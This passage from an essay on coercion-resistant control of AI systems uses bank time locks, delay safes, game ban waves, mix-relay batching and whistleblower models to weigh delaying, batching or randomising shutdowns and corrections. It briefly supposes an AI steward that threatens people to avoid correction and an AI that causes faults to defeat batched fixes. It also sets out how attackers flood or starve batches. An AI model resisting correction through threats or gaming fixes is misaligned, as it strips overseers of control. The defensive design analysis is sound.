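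Publishing the truth later would help the public, but it might only postpone the punishment. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) describes a voting system that keeps votes sealed until a set time and then reveals each one with the voter's pseudonym. A coercer who waits for the reveal learns whether the voter obeyed. A company that had pretended to obey could safely publish the truth only once the coercer could no longer hurt anyone for the deception.

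A one-way rule would not help a keyholder ordered to shut down a useful AI, since the system could not pretend to stop it. That limitation seems acceptable, because the company can usually restart an AI that it stopped unnecessarily. The rule would let the engineer correct a dangerous AI immediately while the man watched a harmless imitation of it. The imitation might fool him for only a few hours, but that could be long enough for the police to reach her brother.

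## Time-locked vaults: delaying the effect

Unlike staged obedience, a time lock gains time without deceiving the coercer. He knows that nobody can carry out his demand before a set hour. American banks adopted time locks in the 1870s, after robbers found it easier to coerce a cashier into opening a vault than to break into it.

### Banks that locked out their own cashiers

By the 1860s, burglars could not always break into a good safe before morning, so gangs went to the cashier's home instead. *Yale Lock Manuf'g Co. and Others v. Norwich Nat. Bank* (1881), a patent ruling by a federal court in Connecticut, dates these "masked burglaries" from 1866. The Cabinet's *Souhegan National Bank robbery remembered* (2019) reprints a report of an 1874 case in Milford, New Hampshire. Six disguised men shut the cashier's wife, children and servant in closets and led him away with a rope around his neck.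 They forced him at gunpoint to open the bank's vaults and took about $30,000.

The lockmaker James Sargent had already tried dividing the secret between two people. In 1868 he patented a pair of combination locks that a bank could set so that both people had to meet to open the vault. According to the Hagley Museum, which holds his patent model, he wanted to thwart burglars who forced the only holder of a combination to go to the bank. But when he later patented a better device, Sargent pointed out that a gang could seize both people.

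His new design put two independent locks on the same bolts. A clock inside the door, which nobody outside could reach, held the bolts shut from closing time until a set hour the next morning. Before that hour, even a cashier who dialed the right combination couldn't open the vault. Afterwards, the combination lock guarded it through the day, when a clock alone would have let anyone open it.

The National Mahaiwe Bank in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, installed a time lock on a Tuesday in 1875. That Friday night, masked men broke into the home of the bank's cashier, Frederick Deland. The Berkshire Edge's *The perilous lives of Great Barrington's 49th Regiment volunteers* quotes his letter about what followed. Deland told the robbers about the clock, but their leader took him to the bank anyway. Deland opened the combination lock, but the bolts did not move. The leader tried them, gave up,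 and admitted on the way back that the lock was "a pretty good thing". The gang tied up the family and left with some bonds from a desk.

A gang did much better in Northampton, in the same state, in January 1876. According to Moffett's *True Detective Stories from the Archives of the Pinkertons*, the robbers beat the cashier, John Whittelsey, for three hours until he gave up his keys and the combination. Moffett writes that the bank had once split the combination between Whittelsey and a clerk, but a safe company's expert, who was secretly working for the gang, persuaded the directors to give Whittelsey all of it. Estimates of the haul run from $1.25 million to $1.6 million, the figure in Mass Moments' *Northampton Bank Receives Ransom Note*. Much of it was securities that belonged to customers.

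The Northampton vault appears not to have had a working time lock, so the robbery there shouldn't count as a failure of time locks. Bank Note History's *Northampton NB/Northampton NB & TC, Northampton, MA (Charter 1018)* shows that the first newspaper reports mentioned a "chronometer lock", but later ones described a combination lock with two dials. The robbers also opened the vault before morning, which a working time lock would have prevented. Investigators linked the same man, John "Red" Leary, to both robberies, though a grand jury declined to indict him for Northampton. If they were right, the time lock in one town may only have led him to rob a bank without one in another town.

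Bankers had long been reluctant to buy a lock that shut out its owner, but the kidnappings changed their minds, as Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks* explains. Sargent's firm charged about $400 for its first mass-produced model in 1874, according to My Time Machines' *A brief history of the time lock industry*, and a time lock could cost as much as the safe it went into. By 1877 time locks were standard, and owners advertised them prominently to discourage robbers. These histories don't compare robbery rates before and after, so they are better evidence of bankers' trust in the locks than of the locks' effect on robberies.

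### Pharmacies and cryptocurrency

A time lock that keeps a safe shut overnight doesn't stop a robber who comes during business hours. Stockwell's 1915 patent, *Time-lock attachment*, describes a device for country banks that starts the clock only when someone begins to open the safe. A customer with a lawful request would have to wait half an hour, but so would a robber, with people walking into the bank.

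Pharmacies now use the same idea to protect opioids. An employee enters a code, and the safe opens only after a delay. CVS Health's *Preventing pharmacy diversion with time delay safes* states that nobody can override the delay. Stores post signs telling robbers about it. CVS installed these safes in 158 stores around Indianapolis in 2015 and told CBS News that pharmacy robberies in that market fell by 70% within a year. Newsday's *CVS installs time-delay pharmacy safes at 140 Long Island stores* reports that the company has since put them in more than 9,000 pharmacies, and that robberies at those stores have fallen by 50% overall.

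The fall in Indianapolis probably overstates what the safes did. CVS began there because robberies were unusually common. *Indiana Leads Country in Pharmacy Robberies* reports more than 130 in the state during part of 2015. An unusually bad year is often followed by a better one anyway. Police were also making arrests, and CVS and Walgreens were hiring off-duty officers as guards, according to The Indy Channel's *Fewer pharmacy robberies in Indy but problem has moved to soft targets*. A CVS executive quoted in WOWO's *Time delay safes now in all Indiana CVS pharmacy locations* credited the safes along with other security measures.

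The Indy Channel reports that some of the robbers moved on to pharmacies in grocery chains, so the fall in robberies at CVS is larger than the benefit to the city. Pharmacy robberies across Indianapolis fell 44%, from 18 in the first 38 days of 2015 to 10 in the same days of 2016, but with numbers this small, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. A delay at one AI company could likewise lead a coercer to target a keyholder at another company where orders take effect at once.

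Some cryptocurrency services have recently started to let customers delay withdrawals. CryptoSlate's *IRL crypto threats* describes a withdrawal lock from the exchange Binance, which hopes that thieves will lose interest in money they can't move immediately. Spark's *Wrench attack* describes a proposed Bitcoin vault that holds a withdrawal for a set period, during which the money can only be sent to a safe address chosen in advance. Nobody seems to have measured whether such locks reduce violence, but cryptocurrency owners have a reason to want them. CertiK (2026) counted 20 publicly reported home invasions aimed at these owners in the first half of 2026, up from one a year earlier.

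### What makes a delay work

A delay deters a coercer only if he knows about it before he threatens anyone. The robbers in Great Barrington had not heard about the three-day-old time lock, so it saved the bank's money but did not spare Deland's family. Deland thought the loss had fallen "on the wrong parties".

Nobody can have a way around the clock either, or the coercer will demand that instead. In *Newbury and Others v. Fowler* (1886), the federal judge Blodgett explained that a dynamite blast against the door could wreck the clockwork and release the bolts. Burglars who had forced the combination out of a cashier could then open the vault. The inventor in that case had added a catch that would hold the bolts if a shock broke the clock. In an earlier patent, which the Connecticut court considered, the inventor put the clock's settings under a locked cover with holes for winding, so that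 the person who wound the clock could not also change the hour. An AI company would similarly need to separate maintaining the system from setting the delay, so that a coercer could not make the maintenance engineer shorten it.

A time lock with no override will sometimes shut out its owner at a bad time. Milken Center for Advancing the American Dream's *In the Vault* describes a Washington bank that set its lock's clock wrong and had workers break through the vault's side wall, a day before the door would have opened on its own. A company that had to wait a day to stop a dangerous AI might face much worse than lost time and a broken wall.

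For a time lock to work, the coercer must also be unable to wait it out. A burglar in 1875 had to leave before the town woke up, but CryptoSlate warns that a gang able to hold someone for days could outlast a withdrawal lock. As with co-signers, the protection depends on whether the coercer can reach the person who can stop the transfer. *A design bar for coercion resistant custody*, a forum post by user1, describes the deciding factor as "reachability, not delay length".

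A robber may hurt a victim even if he believes the victim can't obey. When the James gang raided a bank in Northfield, Minnesota, in September 1876, the acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, told them a time lock prevented him from opening the safe. *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, a history by the OCC, a US bank regulator, says the safe was unlocked. The robbers believed Heywood and never tried the door, but they still shot him dead.

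### Delaying a change that a coercer demands

Deland obeyed the robbers and opened the combination lock in front of their leader. This did no harm because the clock still held the bolts. The same approach could protect a keyholder ordered to make an AI more dangerous, because she could obey safely and would have no disobedience to hide.

A company could delay any loosening of an AI's restrictions by 48 hours, during which staff in other cities can cancel it. Suppose a criminal forces an engineer to remove the restriction on helping with fraud. She submits the change while he watches, using a duress code that alerts her colleagues. If they cancel 90% of such orders, the change appears 10% of the time when she obeys and never when she doesn't. A criminal who sees only the AI has an advantage of 0.1 in telling whether she obeyed. One who watches her submit the order knows she obeyed, but has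 no reason to punish her for it.

This depends on the colleagues noticing the harmful change, which they could easily overlook among dozens of routine ones, especially if the duress code failed. The company would also have to decide which changes count as loosening a restriction, and a coercer would tell the engineer to label the harmful one as an urgent safety fix. Delaying every change would prevent this, but it would also delay real safety fixes by two days.

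A coercer might instead demand that she shut down a useful AI. A delay would give her colleagues time to cancel that order too, but it would also hold up a genuine emergency shutdown. Since an unnecessary shutdown is usually easy to reverse, it seems better to let shutdowns take effect at once and delay only restarts and loosened restrictions.

### Delaying a shutdown that a coercer forbids

A time lock keeps a vault shut, which is its safe state, while delaying a shutdown leaves a dangerous AI running. Delay is therefore much less attractive when the coercer demands that the AI be left alone.

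Suppose the engineer gives her order on Saturday morning and sets it to take effect on Monday morning. The man threatening her brother sees the AI run all weekend, as it would have if she had obeyed. His advantage is zero until Monday morning and close to 1 after that. She and her brother are safe if the police have arrested him by then, but if he is still free and watching, the delay has only postponed the punishment.

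A bank vault's delay needs to be public, but publicity would make things worse for her. If everyone knows that shutdowns take exactly 48 hours, the man can count back from Monday and work out that somebody gave the order while he was threatening her. She would be safer if she chose the delay herself and kept it secret. Carrying out many orders at once, as game companies do with bans, would also make it harder to tell when an order was given.

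The right length for a delay depends on how long the man remains a threat and how much harm the AI does in the meantime. As an illustration, say that coercion lasts T days on average and is equally likely to end on any day, however long it has already lasted. The length of coercion then follows an exponential distribution, and the probability that the coercer is still a threat after a delay of D days is e^(−D/T). If the faulty AI does an expected harm of h per day, the delay costs h × D. Let L be the harm he does if he punishes her, and assume that he always does so if he is still a threat when the AI stops. The total expected harm is:

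h × D + L × e^(−D/T)

Without a delay, the total is L. A delay therefore does more harm than it prevents whenever h × D is greater than L × (1 − e^(−D/T)). If h × T is less than L, the total is smallest with a delay of T × ln(L / (h × T)); otherwise, it is smallest with no delay.

In the table, L is 100 and h is 5, so each day of running the faulty AI does a twentieth as much harm as the punishment. The last column gives the average harm, h × T, if she obeys until the threat is over and then shuts the AI down immediately.

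| Average length of coercion | Best delay | Chance he is still a threat | Total harm with that delay | Total harm if she waits him out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 26 hours | 1% | 7 | 1 |
| 2 days | 4.6 days | 10% | 33 | 10 |
| 10 days | 6.9 days | 50% | 85 | 50 |
| 20 days | none | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 60 days | none | 100% | 100 | 300 |

A delay helps considerably against a coercer who soon gives up, but it can still be too long. If the coercion lasts two days on average, any delay of more than about 20 days does more harm than stopping the AI at once and accepting the punishment. The limit is shorter for a more dangerous AI. If the AI did 50 units of harm a day instead of 5, no delay would be worthwhile against the same coercer.

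Waiting until the man leaves before ordering the shutdown works better than the best fixed delay in every row where a delay helps. With a fixed delay, the AI sometimes keeps running after he has gone and sometimes stops while he is still there. So a delayed order is useful mainly to a keyholder who can't tell when the threat has ended, or who may not get another chance to give the order. For example, if the man is about to take her credentials, she could schedule the shutdown before he does.

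The company should not impose such a delay on every shutdown. If one shutdown order in 100 comes from a keyholder under threat, even perfect protection would prevent an average of 1 unit of harm per order, while a one-day delay would cause 5.

The exponential assumption overestimates how long some coercers will persist. With an average stay of six hours, it gives a 26% chance that a burglar is still there after eight, though a burglar who has to leave by dawn will certainly be gone. It may underestimate how long others will persist, since someone who has kept up a threat for a year will probably continue. T also has to measure how long the coercer remains able to carry out his threat, which may be much longer than he spends in the room, since the man who knows where her brother lives can leave on Saturday and come back in a month.

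### Coercers who can outlast any delay

A state can keep watching a keyholder, or hold her relatives, for as long as its government lasts. If its coercion lasts five years on average, a 30-day delay leaves a 98% chance that the threat remains when the AI stops. Reducing that chance to 10% would take a delay of about 11.5 years. A state may also be able to bypass the delay by changing the law that sets it or seizing the computers that enforce it.

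The hardest case is a permanent AI steward that uses threats to avoid correction. A permanent steward is an AI that people have put in charge of something indefinitely, such as a power grid or a public treasury. A complete shutdown removes the AI as soon as the order takes effect. Delaying the shutdown would only give it more time to discover the order and recruit an accomplice to carry out its threat.

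A smaller correction would leave the steward running. T would then have no limit, so the chance that the coercer is still present would stay at 100% however long the delay, and each day of waiting would add harm without adding protection. The keyholder would be safe if the correction also removed the steward's willingness to carry out its threats, but it could do that without a delay.

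## Ban waves in online games: acting in batches

A delayed order still stands out if it takes effect alone. Online game companies delay many of their bans and then carry out hundreds or thousands together, in what players call a ban wave. Cheat developers try to work out why an account was banned, much as a coercer tries to work out who ordered a change to an AI.

### Why companies delay bans

Cheating software might aim a player's gun automatically or play the game while the player sleeps. If a company banned every cheater on detection, the software's developer could change one part of the program, open a new account, and see whether the company banned that too. In *Vanguard x VALORANT*, Chavez, a data engineer at Riot Games, describes how the developer could learn what the company was detecting after a few rounds of this, remove it, and sell the program as "undetected" again. Riot banned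 more than 3.6 million accounts for cheating in the shooting game Valorant between 2020 and 2024. It often detects a cheater immediately but waits before banning the account.

Delaying bans slows the developer down. If the developer needs five tests to find the part that Riot detects, the search takes less than a week when each ban comes within a day, but five months when bans come once a month. The results are also harder to interpret. In the talk *Playing Dirty Without Cheating* (2025), security researchers who studied what gets players banned said they had tried many things and couldn't tell which one had triggered the ban.

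Valve, which runs the game store Steam, has used ban waves for at least 15 years. *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (2011) explains that Valve's anti-cheat system delays bans and issues them in waves to slow the arms race with cheat developers. PC Gamer's *Valve doled out nearly six months' worth of bans* reports five waves in December 2018, just after one of Valve's most popular games became free. They banned more than 600,000 accounts, compared with 103,743 the month before. In September 2026, the publisher 2K Games issued its first wave of permanent bans in a new basketball game. *No Crying Foul* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the bans covered cheating since August 26, about a month earlier.

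Companies also delay bans for reasons other than hiding their methods. In June 2020 Blizzard, which makes World of Warcraft, announced it had closed or suspended over 74,000 accounts in a month, the latest of them in a batch. It said it often needed time to prove that a program was controlling a character, and it didn't present the batch as a way to hide anything. Blizzard's *Actions Taken Against Exploitation*, posted two weeks later, says the company was also removing 2,000 to 3,000 accounts on a typical day. Jagex, which makes RuneScape, leaves some suspects alone because it isn't yet sure about them. RuneScape Support's *I reported one or more players for cheating* (2025) says around half of the accounts reported for automated play turn out to be innocent.

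A wave can even be unplanned. In July 2024, Riot banned 35,000 League of Legends accounts in under 48 hours because its anti-cheat staff had just returned from their summer break, according to mirageofpenguins in */dev*, the company's developer blog.

Cheaters keep playing during the delay. In League of Legends they played fewer than ten games before a ban, down from more than 45 under Riot's previous system. mirageofpenguins describes the remaining delay as mostly deliberate. Chavez concedes that honest players lose ranking points to these cheaters, and says Riot was building a feature to give the points back. An AI company could rarely undo the harm from a delayed correction so neatly.

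Nobody outside the companies seems to have measured whether waves work better than instant bans. Waves don't stop cheating. *Identify As A Human Does* (2024) reports that cheat developers usually update their programs within a few days of a mass ban, because they learn from it that the company can detect the current version. Wowhead's *Combating Botting and Exploitative Accounts in Season of Discovery Phase 2* quotes Blizzard staff saying that botting can increase after a wave, as the people running the bots open new accounts.

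In early 2014 Valve began looking for traces of the servers that some cheats contacted to confirm that a user had paid. It marked 570 players for a later ban, but Tom's Hardware's *Valve Says Its Anti-cheat System Doesn't Spy on Users* reports that cheat developers found a way around the method after 13 days. Rose (2014), in *Gabe Newell gives some rare insight into Valve Anti-Cheat system*, quotes Valve's head, Gabe Newell, as wanting cheats to cost their makers and users more than they gain from them.

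A developer with enough accounts can also get around the delay by running tests in parallel. By trying each of thirty features on a separate account, the developer could find out from a single wave which ones a company detects. The company could prevent this by leaving some detected accounts unbanned for a while. Riot Games may have been partly describing this in an earlier */dev* post about hiding its methods behind "seemingly arbitrary bans".

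NetEase, the publisher of Marvel Rivals, chose to act quickly instead. VGC's *Marvel Rivals executes ‘immediate, targeted purge’ after cheating spikes following weekend update* (2026) reports that the company banned 485 accounts within four days of an update in May 2026, then promised to immediately ban anyone who used the same cheats. This removes cheaters sooner, but it also lets cheat developers quickly find out whether NetEase still detects a modified cheat.

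### How anonymous mail relays use batches

Researchers worked out the theory of batching to make email anonymous. A mail relay called a mix collects messages from many senders and sends them on together. Encryption makes each message look different when it leaves, so an onlooker who sees ten messages go in and ten come out can't match them up. The mix networks that shuffle ballots use the same idea.

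Serjantov, Dingledine and Syverson (2002), in *From a Trickle to a Flood*, compared several rules for when a mix should send its messages:

- A threshold mix waits until it has n messages and then sends them all. Each message hides among n, but it may wait forever if no others arrive.
- A timed mix sends whatever it has every t seconds. Messages wait t/2 on average, but if only one arrives in that time, it leaves alone.
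- A pool mix holds back some messages each time, chosen at random, and sends the rest. An onlooker can't be sure which batch a particular message left in.

These rules protect people from an attacker who only watches. An attacker who can also delay other people's messages and add his own can isolate the message he wants to follow.

An attacker can trace a message through a threshold mix by flooding the batch. He holds back the target message and sends his own messages until the mix empties. He then fills the next batch of n with the target and n − 1 more of his own messages. He recognizes his own when they come out, so the remaining one is the target. If n is 100, the attack takes at most 198 messages.

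Against a timed mix, the attacker holds back the target message until the mix has just sent its messages, then lets it in and blocks all others until the next sending time, so the target leaves alone. Serjantov and colleagues point out that a message can also leave alone without an attacker when traffic is low.

With a pool mix, flooding takes more rounds and more messages. In one example, the mix sends 100 messages at a time and keeps 60. The attacker needs five rounds, or 500 of his own messages, before he can expect fewer than one of the original 60 to remain. After nine rounds, he has a 99% chance of having cleared them all. He then has to flush out the target, and he can't know in advance how many rounds that will take. The tradeoff is that users wait an average of 1.6 rounds instead of one.

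### Filling or starving a batch of corrections

An AI company could use any of these rules to release corrections, but a coercer could probably adapt the attacks too. Suppose the company waits until it has ten corrections and then releases them together. A coercer could report nine faults he had found. He would know what fixing them looks like, so he could ignore those changes and examine the tenth. If the AI were the coercer, it might cause the nine faults.

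If the company releases corrections every Monday, the coercer can make his threat on Monday afternoon. If the next release then includes a correction he has forbidden, the keyholder probably requested it after the threat. He can also wait for a quiet week, such as a holiday week, or threaten the other keyholders so that they request fewer corrections.

A pool would make his job harder, but it would also delay some safety fixes at random. With the proportions in the mail example, a fix would have a 5% chance of still being in the pool after three releases. That risk might be tolerable if the chatbot is slightly too talkative, but not if it helps people commit fraud.

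Unpredictable delays also make a company harder to supervise. Serjantov and colleagues observed that a dishonest mix can abuse the freedom to delay messages, which protects an honest mix, by holding a message until it can be isolated. Similarly, an AI company that may hold corrections for an unspecified time can protect its keyholders, but it can also neglect a dangerous fault and call the delay a security measure.

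### What a batch can and can't hide

A batch can hide the date on which someone requested a correction. Suppose a man threatens a keyholder on Friday, and the AI changes in Monday's release. The request could date from any time since the previous Monday, so the keyholder can say she made it on Wednesday, before the threat. He will believe her only if she could no longer withdraw the request on Friday, since otherwise he would have told her to. The excuse also works only for the first release after the threat.

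A batch can also hide who requested a correction if several people could have requested it. For example, if twenty employees can ask for the same change, the release doesn't show which of them did. A sole keyholder doesn't get this protection, because nobody else could have made the request.

But a batch can't hide what the company corrected. Mail relays work because encrypted messages of the same length look alike. Bans also look alike, since the company closes the account whichever part of the program it detected. Corrections to an AI change its behavior in different ways, and those differences are visible even when a hundred corrections are released together. A coercer who cares about fraud can ask the AI for help with it before and after the release and compare the answers.

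A keyholder's protection therefore depends on how many other corrections in the batch have the same visible effect. The figures below are calculated from a model in which this number follows a Poisson distribution with mean m and is unrelated to the keyholder's decision, and in which the next batch always includes any correction she requests.

If the keyholder obeys an order not to request a correction, the effect is missing from the batch only when nobody else has asked for it, which happens with probability e^(−m). If she disobeys, the effect is never missing. The coercer's best rule is to conclude that she obeyed when he doesn't see the effect, so his advantage is:

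e^(−m) − 0 = e^(−m)

He does better if he can count the corrections, for example from the company's release notes. He then has to work out whether a randomly varying count is one higher than it would otherwise have been, like a coercer counting invalid ballots after an election.

| Average number of similar corrections in the batch (m) | Advantage if he sees only whether the effect occurred | Advantage if he can count the corrections |
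|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.13 |

Three similar corrections per batch are enough to reduce the coercer's advantage to 0.05 if he can't count them, but the company needs about 64 if he can. Detailed release notes are otherwise good practice, but they would let him count the corrections and so remove much of the keyholder's protection.

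The company can raise m by releasing corrections less often. Suppose it makes three similar corrections a month. With monthly batches, the coercer's advantage is 0.05, and a correction waits about two weeks on average. With weekly batches, the wait falls to half a week, but his advantage rises to 0.50. Long intervals make sense only for faults that do little harm while they await correction.

### Many small corrections or one shutdown

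Batching works best for a company that runs many similar AI systems and often makes the same minor correction to them. For example, a chain of shops might have 30 AI agents that approve refunds. Twenty employees can ask for a lower spending limit for any agent, and the company applies the new limits every Sunday night. On average, it lowers three limits a week.

A criminal who profits from the refunds orders one employee not to change the limits. If she disobeys and he notices only that the chain has become stricter somewhere, his advantage is 0.05. The chain pays a few bad refunds because of the delay.

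Her protection depends on the criminal watching the whole chain. If he uses one particular agent, only corrections to that agent can hide hers, and these average 0.1 a week, so his advantage is 0.90. Threatening all twenty employees would also help him. If the threats cut the whole chain's average from 3 corrections a week to 0.3, his advantage when watching the chain would rise from 0.05 to 0.74.

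Batching works much less well for the engineer who wants to shut down a single AI. Suppose other people at her company could also shut it down, and did so about once a year for unrelated reasons. With weekly batches, m would be about 0.02, and the man threatening her would have an advantage of 0.98. Raising m to 3 would require three-year batches, and the AI would keep running for an average of 18 months after she ordered it to stop.

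The company could add dummy shutdowns, as some mail relays add dummy messages. But each dummy shutdown would interrupt the service for every user, a much greater burden than sending an extra message. An average of three a week would hide when the engineer stopped the AI, but not that it stayed off afterwards.

A company could therefore reasonably batch minor restrictions and carry out shutdowns immediately. Other people's orders would not help hide the engineer's, but weekly batches would have given her almost no concealment and would have left the AI running until the next batch.

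## Whistleblowers under threat: acting at random

If other people's orders can't hide a shutdown, a company could try to hide it among shutdowns that nobody ordered, much as dummy ballots hide a real one. Economists have studied this idea as a way to protect whistleblowers, whose reports can leak in the same way. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026) points out that an organization may never see the report against it but does see the audit that follows.

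Employees have good reason to fear retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) studied past whistleblowers to advise on an office for people who report misconduct at AI companies. Between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and fear of it discouraged people in more than 40% of the cases.

A 1947 treaty, the *Convention (No. 81) concerning Labour Inspection in Industry and Commerce*, forbids labor inspectors to hint to an employer that a complaint prompted their visit. But if inspectors visit only after complaints, the employer can infer that someone complained. The rule protects workers only if inspectors also visit when no one has complained.

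### The official, the witness and the authority

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, worked out how often an authority has to act without a complaint. Their model has an official who may be corrupt, a witness who knows whether he is, and an authority that can intervene, for example by opening an investigation. They move in this order:

1. The authority publicly commits to two probabilities. It will intervene with probability σ₁ if the witness reports corruption and σ₀ if she doesn't.
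2. The official decides whether to be corrupt. He also tells the witness how badly he will hurt her if the authority intervenes.
3. The witness secretly sends the authority a message.
4. The authority intervenes or not, according to the probabilities it announced.
5. The official sees whether it has intervened, and carries out his threat if it has.

The person making the threat never sees the message, so he has to tie his threat to the intervention. An intervention happens with probability σ₁ after a report and σ₀, the baseline rate, without one. The intervention ratio, λ, is σ₁/σ₀. If λ is 10, an intervention is ten times as likely after a report as without one.

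In slightly simplified notation, the payoffs are:

Official: g × c − d(c) × i − k(r)

Witness: s × c + v(c, m) × i − r

Authority: −H × c + y(c) × i

The variable c is 1 if the official is corrupt, m is 1 if the witness reports him, and i is 1 if the authority intervenes. Otherwise they are 0. The official gains g from corruption and loses d(c) from an intervention. He hurts the witness by r and loses k(r) by doing so. Corruption changes the witness's payoff by s and reduces the authority's by H. An intervention is worth v to the witness and y to the authority. In the basic version, a corrupt official who was sure to face an intervention would lose more than he gained, and an honest official would lose nothing from one. Intervening against an honest official is a waste for the authority, but no worse than letting corruption happen.

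If witnesses always told the truth, the authority should intervene after every report and never otherwise. No official would then risk being corrupt. But under that policy an intervention proves to a corrupt official that the witness reported him, so he can threaten to ruin her if the authority intervenes. She keeps quiet, the authority never intervenes, and he never has to carry out the threat.

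The same reasoning applies when σ₀ is small but not zero. A witness to corruption reports it if this is at least as good for her as silence:

σ₁ × (v(1, 1) − r) ≥ σ₀ × (v(1, 0) − r)

Solving for r shows that she reports unless the official threatens her with more than:

r* = (λ × v(1, 1) − v(1, 0)) / (λ − 1)

He then compares two costs. If he lets her report, he faces an intervention with probability σ₁. If he silences her, the probability is only σ₀, but he has to punish her whenever an intervention happens anyway. He therefore silences her if:

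d(1) + k(r*) < λ × d(1)

When λ is high, the person threatening a witness can silence her with a smaller threat and seldom has to carry it out. To keep witnesses talking, the authority has to lower λ by sometimes intervening without a report.

### A worked example

In a numerical example from the paper, corruption is worth 5 to the official. An intervention costs him 10 if he is corrupt and nothing if he is honest, and hurting the witness by r costs him 20r. An intervention against a corrupt official is worth 4 to her if she reported him and 1 if she didn't. She loses 2 from an intervention against an honest official, so she has no reason to lie. The best policy follows in five steps:

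1. The official can silence the witness by threatening slightly more than r* = (4λ − 1)/(λ − 1).
2. If he lets her report, interventions cost him 10σ₁ on average. If he silences her, they cost him (10 + 20r*)σ₀. Silencing her is cheaper when 10λ > 10 + 20r*.
3. Substituting for r* and simplifying gives (λ − 1)² > 2(4λ − 1), or λ² − 10λ + 3 > 0. Since λ is above 1, this holds when λ is greater than 5 + √22, about 9.7.
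4. Corruption doesn't pay if 10σ₁ is at least 5, so the authority needs to act on at least 50% of reports.
5. The authority wants to bother as few honest officials as possible, so it chooses the lowest σ₀ that keeps λ at 9.7. This is 0.5/9.7, or about 5%.

The table compares this policy with others, using the same payoffs. The fourth column is the average loss to a corrupt official who takes whichever of his two options loses him less. A loss of 5 is enough to deter him, because in the model he stays honest if he has nothing to gain.

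| Intervenes after a report (σ₁) | Intervenes without one (σ₀) | Ratio (λ) | Corrupt official's average loss | Would he silence the witness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | never | infinite | 0 | yes |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 0.9 | yes |
| 100% | 5.4% | 18.7 | 5 | yes |
| 50% | 5.2% | 9.7 | 5 | no |
| 100% | 10.3% | 9.7 | 10 | no |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 5 | no |

In the last row, the authority ignores reports and investigates half of all officials at random. Listening to witnesses lets it investigate only about 5% of honest officials.

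In this example, ignoring half of the reports lowers the baseline rate needed to deter the official only from 5.4% to 5.2%. But if the authority acted on every report with a baseline rate of 5.4%, an official who stood to gain more than 5 would still be corrupt and would silence the witness, so the authority would never hear about him. To act on every report and still have witnesses come forward, it needs a baseline rate of about 10%.

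None of these policies makes the witness anonymous. The official's advantage in telling whether she obeyed is σ₁ − σ₀, which is 0.45 under the best policy, and 0.90 when the authority acts on every report and 10.3% of non-reports. She is protected mainly because he would have to punish her even when she had obeyed, and punishing her has serious drawbacks for him.

In the example, carrying out a threat big enough to silence the whistleblower lowers the official's payoff by 87, while corruption raises it by only 5. If hurting her by r lowered his payoff by r instead of 20r, the critical ratio would fall from 9.7 to about 1.8, and the best policy would be to intervene after 50% of reports and 28% of non-reports. If hurting her didn't lower his payoff at all, he would silence her at any ratio above 1.

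A change at a British regulator fits the theory. Until 2004, the Financial Reporting Review Panel investigated company accounts only when someone complained. It then also began opening 180 to 270 investigations a year on its own initiative, and complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to 50. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that auditors, who depend on the companies they audit for business, felt safer complaining once an investigation no longer implied that they had complained. They treat this only as an anecdote, because Europe was also unifying its accounting standards at the time.

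### False reports and innocent officials

Random interventions can backfire if they hurt honest officials. In another of the paper's examples, an honest official loses 4.5 from an intervention and a corrupt one loses 10. Suppose the authority acts on 60% of reports. A corrupt official gains 5 and loses 6 on average, for a net payoff of −1. If the authority also intervenes in 10% of cases without a report, an honest official loses 0.45 on average, so honesty is the better choice. If it raises that rate to 30%, he loses 1.35 on average and would do better to be corrupt.

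Some witnesses are also malicious, meaning they gain from an intervention against an honest official. Randomness gives them deniability too, an effect Chassang and Padró i Miquel call "empowering the scoundrels". Even an honest official may then have to threaten a witness to stop her from lying about him.

An authority can't learn much from the number of complaints alone. If it receives none, there may be no corruption, or every witness may be too frightened to speak. In Kenya, communities that suffered from corruption in a World Bank program reportedly kept quiet because they feared losing later projects.

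To get around this, the paper proposes that the authority first lower λ until witnesses start to complain, then raise σ₁ and σ₀ by the same factor. The second step leaves λ unchanged, so witnesses are as willing to complain as before, and any change in complaints must come from officials who changed their behavior. If the authority doubled both rates and the share of officials facing complaints fell from 30% to 12%, at least 18% of officials must have stopped being corrupt. The method needs many officials and witnesses, so a company with five keyholders could not use it.

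### Surveys that add false complaints

Researchers have tested deniability on real workers, though only in surveys. The oldest method is randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. In one version, a worker rolls a die that the interviewer can't see. If she rolls a 1 or 2, she answers "yes" regardless of the truth, and otherwise she answers honestly. If everyone follows the instructions, a worker with something to report always says "yes", and a worker with nothing to report says it a third of the time, so λ is 3.

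But a worker who rolls a 1 can say "no". If only a tenth of the workers with nothing to report follow the instruction to say "yes", λ rises to 30. A manager could also order his whole team to say "no" whatever they roll, and anyone who still said "yes" would probably have something to report.

Hard garbling avoids this problem because the survey system changes the answers itself. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) found in laboratory experiments that hard garbling worked better than asking people directly. Randomized response did better than the paper's theory predicted, but people's behavior moved closer to the theory when they could learn from others' experience, so an organization that used randomized response for years might find that it stopped working.

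Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried hard garbling at two garment factories in Bangladesh. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They questioned roughly half of the workers directly. For the others, the system recorded a random 20% of "no" answers as "yes", and the interviewers explained this before asking.

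The researchers could remove the false complaints from the total, though not from any one worker's record. Suppose 24.56% of the recorded answers are "yes". The share of workers who really said "yes" is then:

(24.56% − 20%) / (1 − 20%) = 5.7%

This is the rate of physical harassment they estimated with hard garbling. If a manager got hold of the records, only about 23% of the complaints in them would be real.

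Workers were much more willing to report harassment under this system. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from a base of 1.5% of workers, and reports of sexual harassment rose by 271%, from 1.8%. Reports of threats rose by 45%, from a higher base of 9.9%. Each rate rose by between four and five percentage points.

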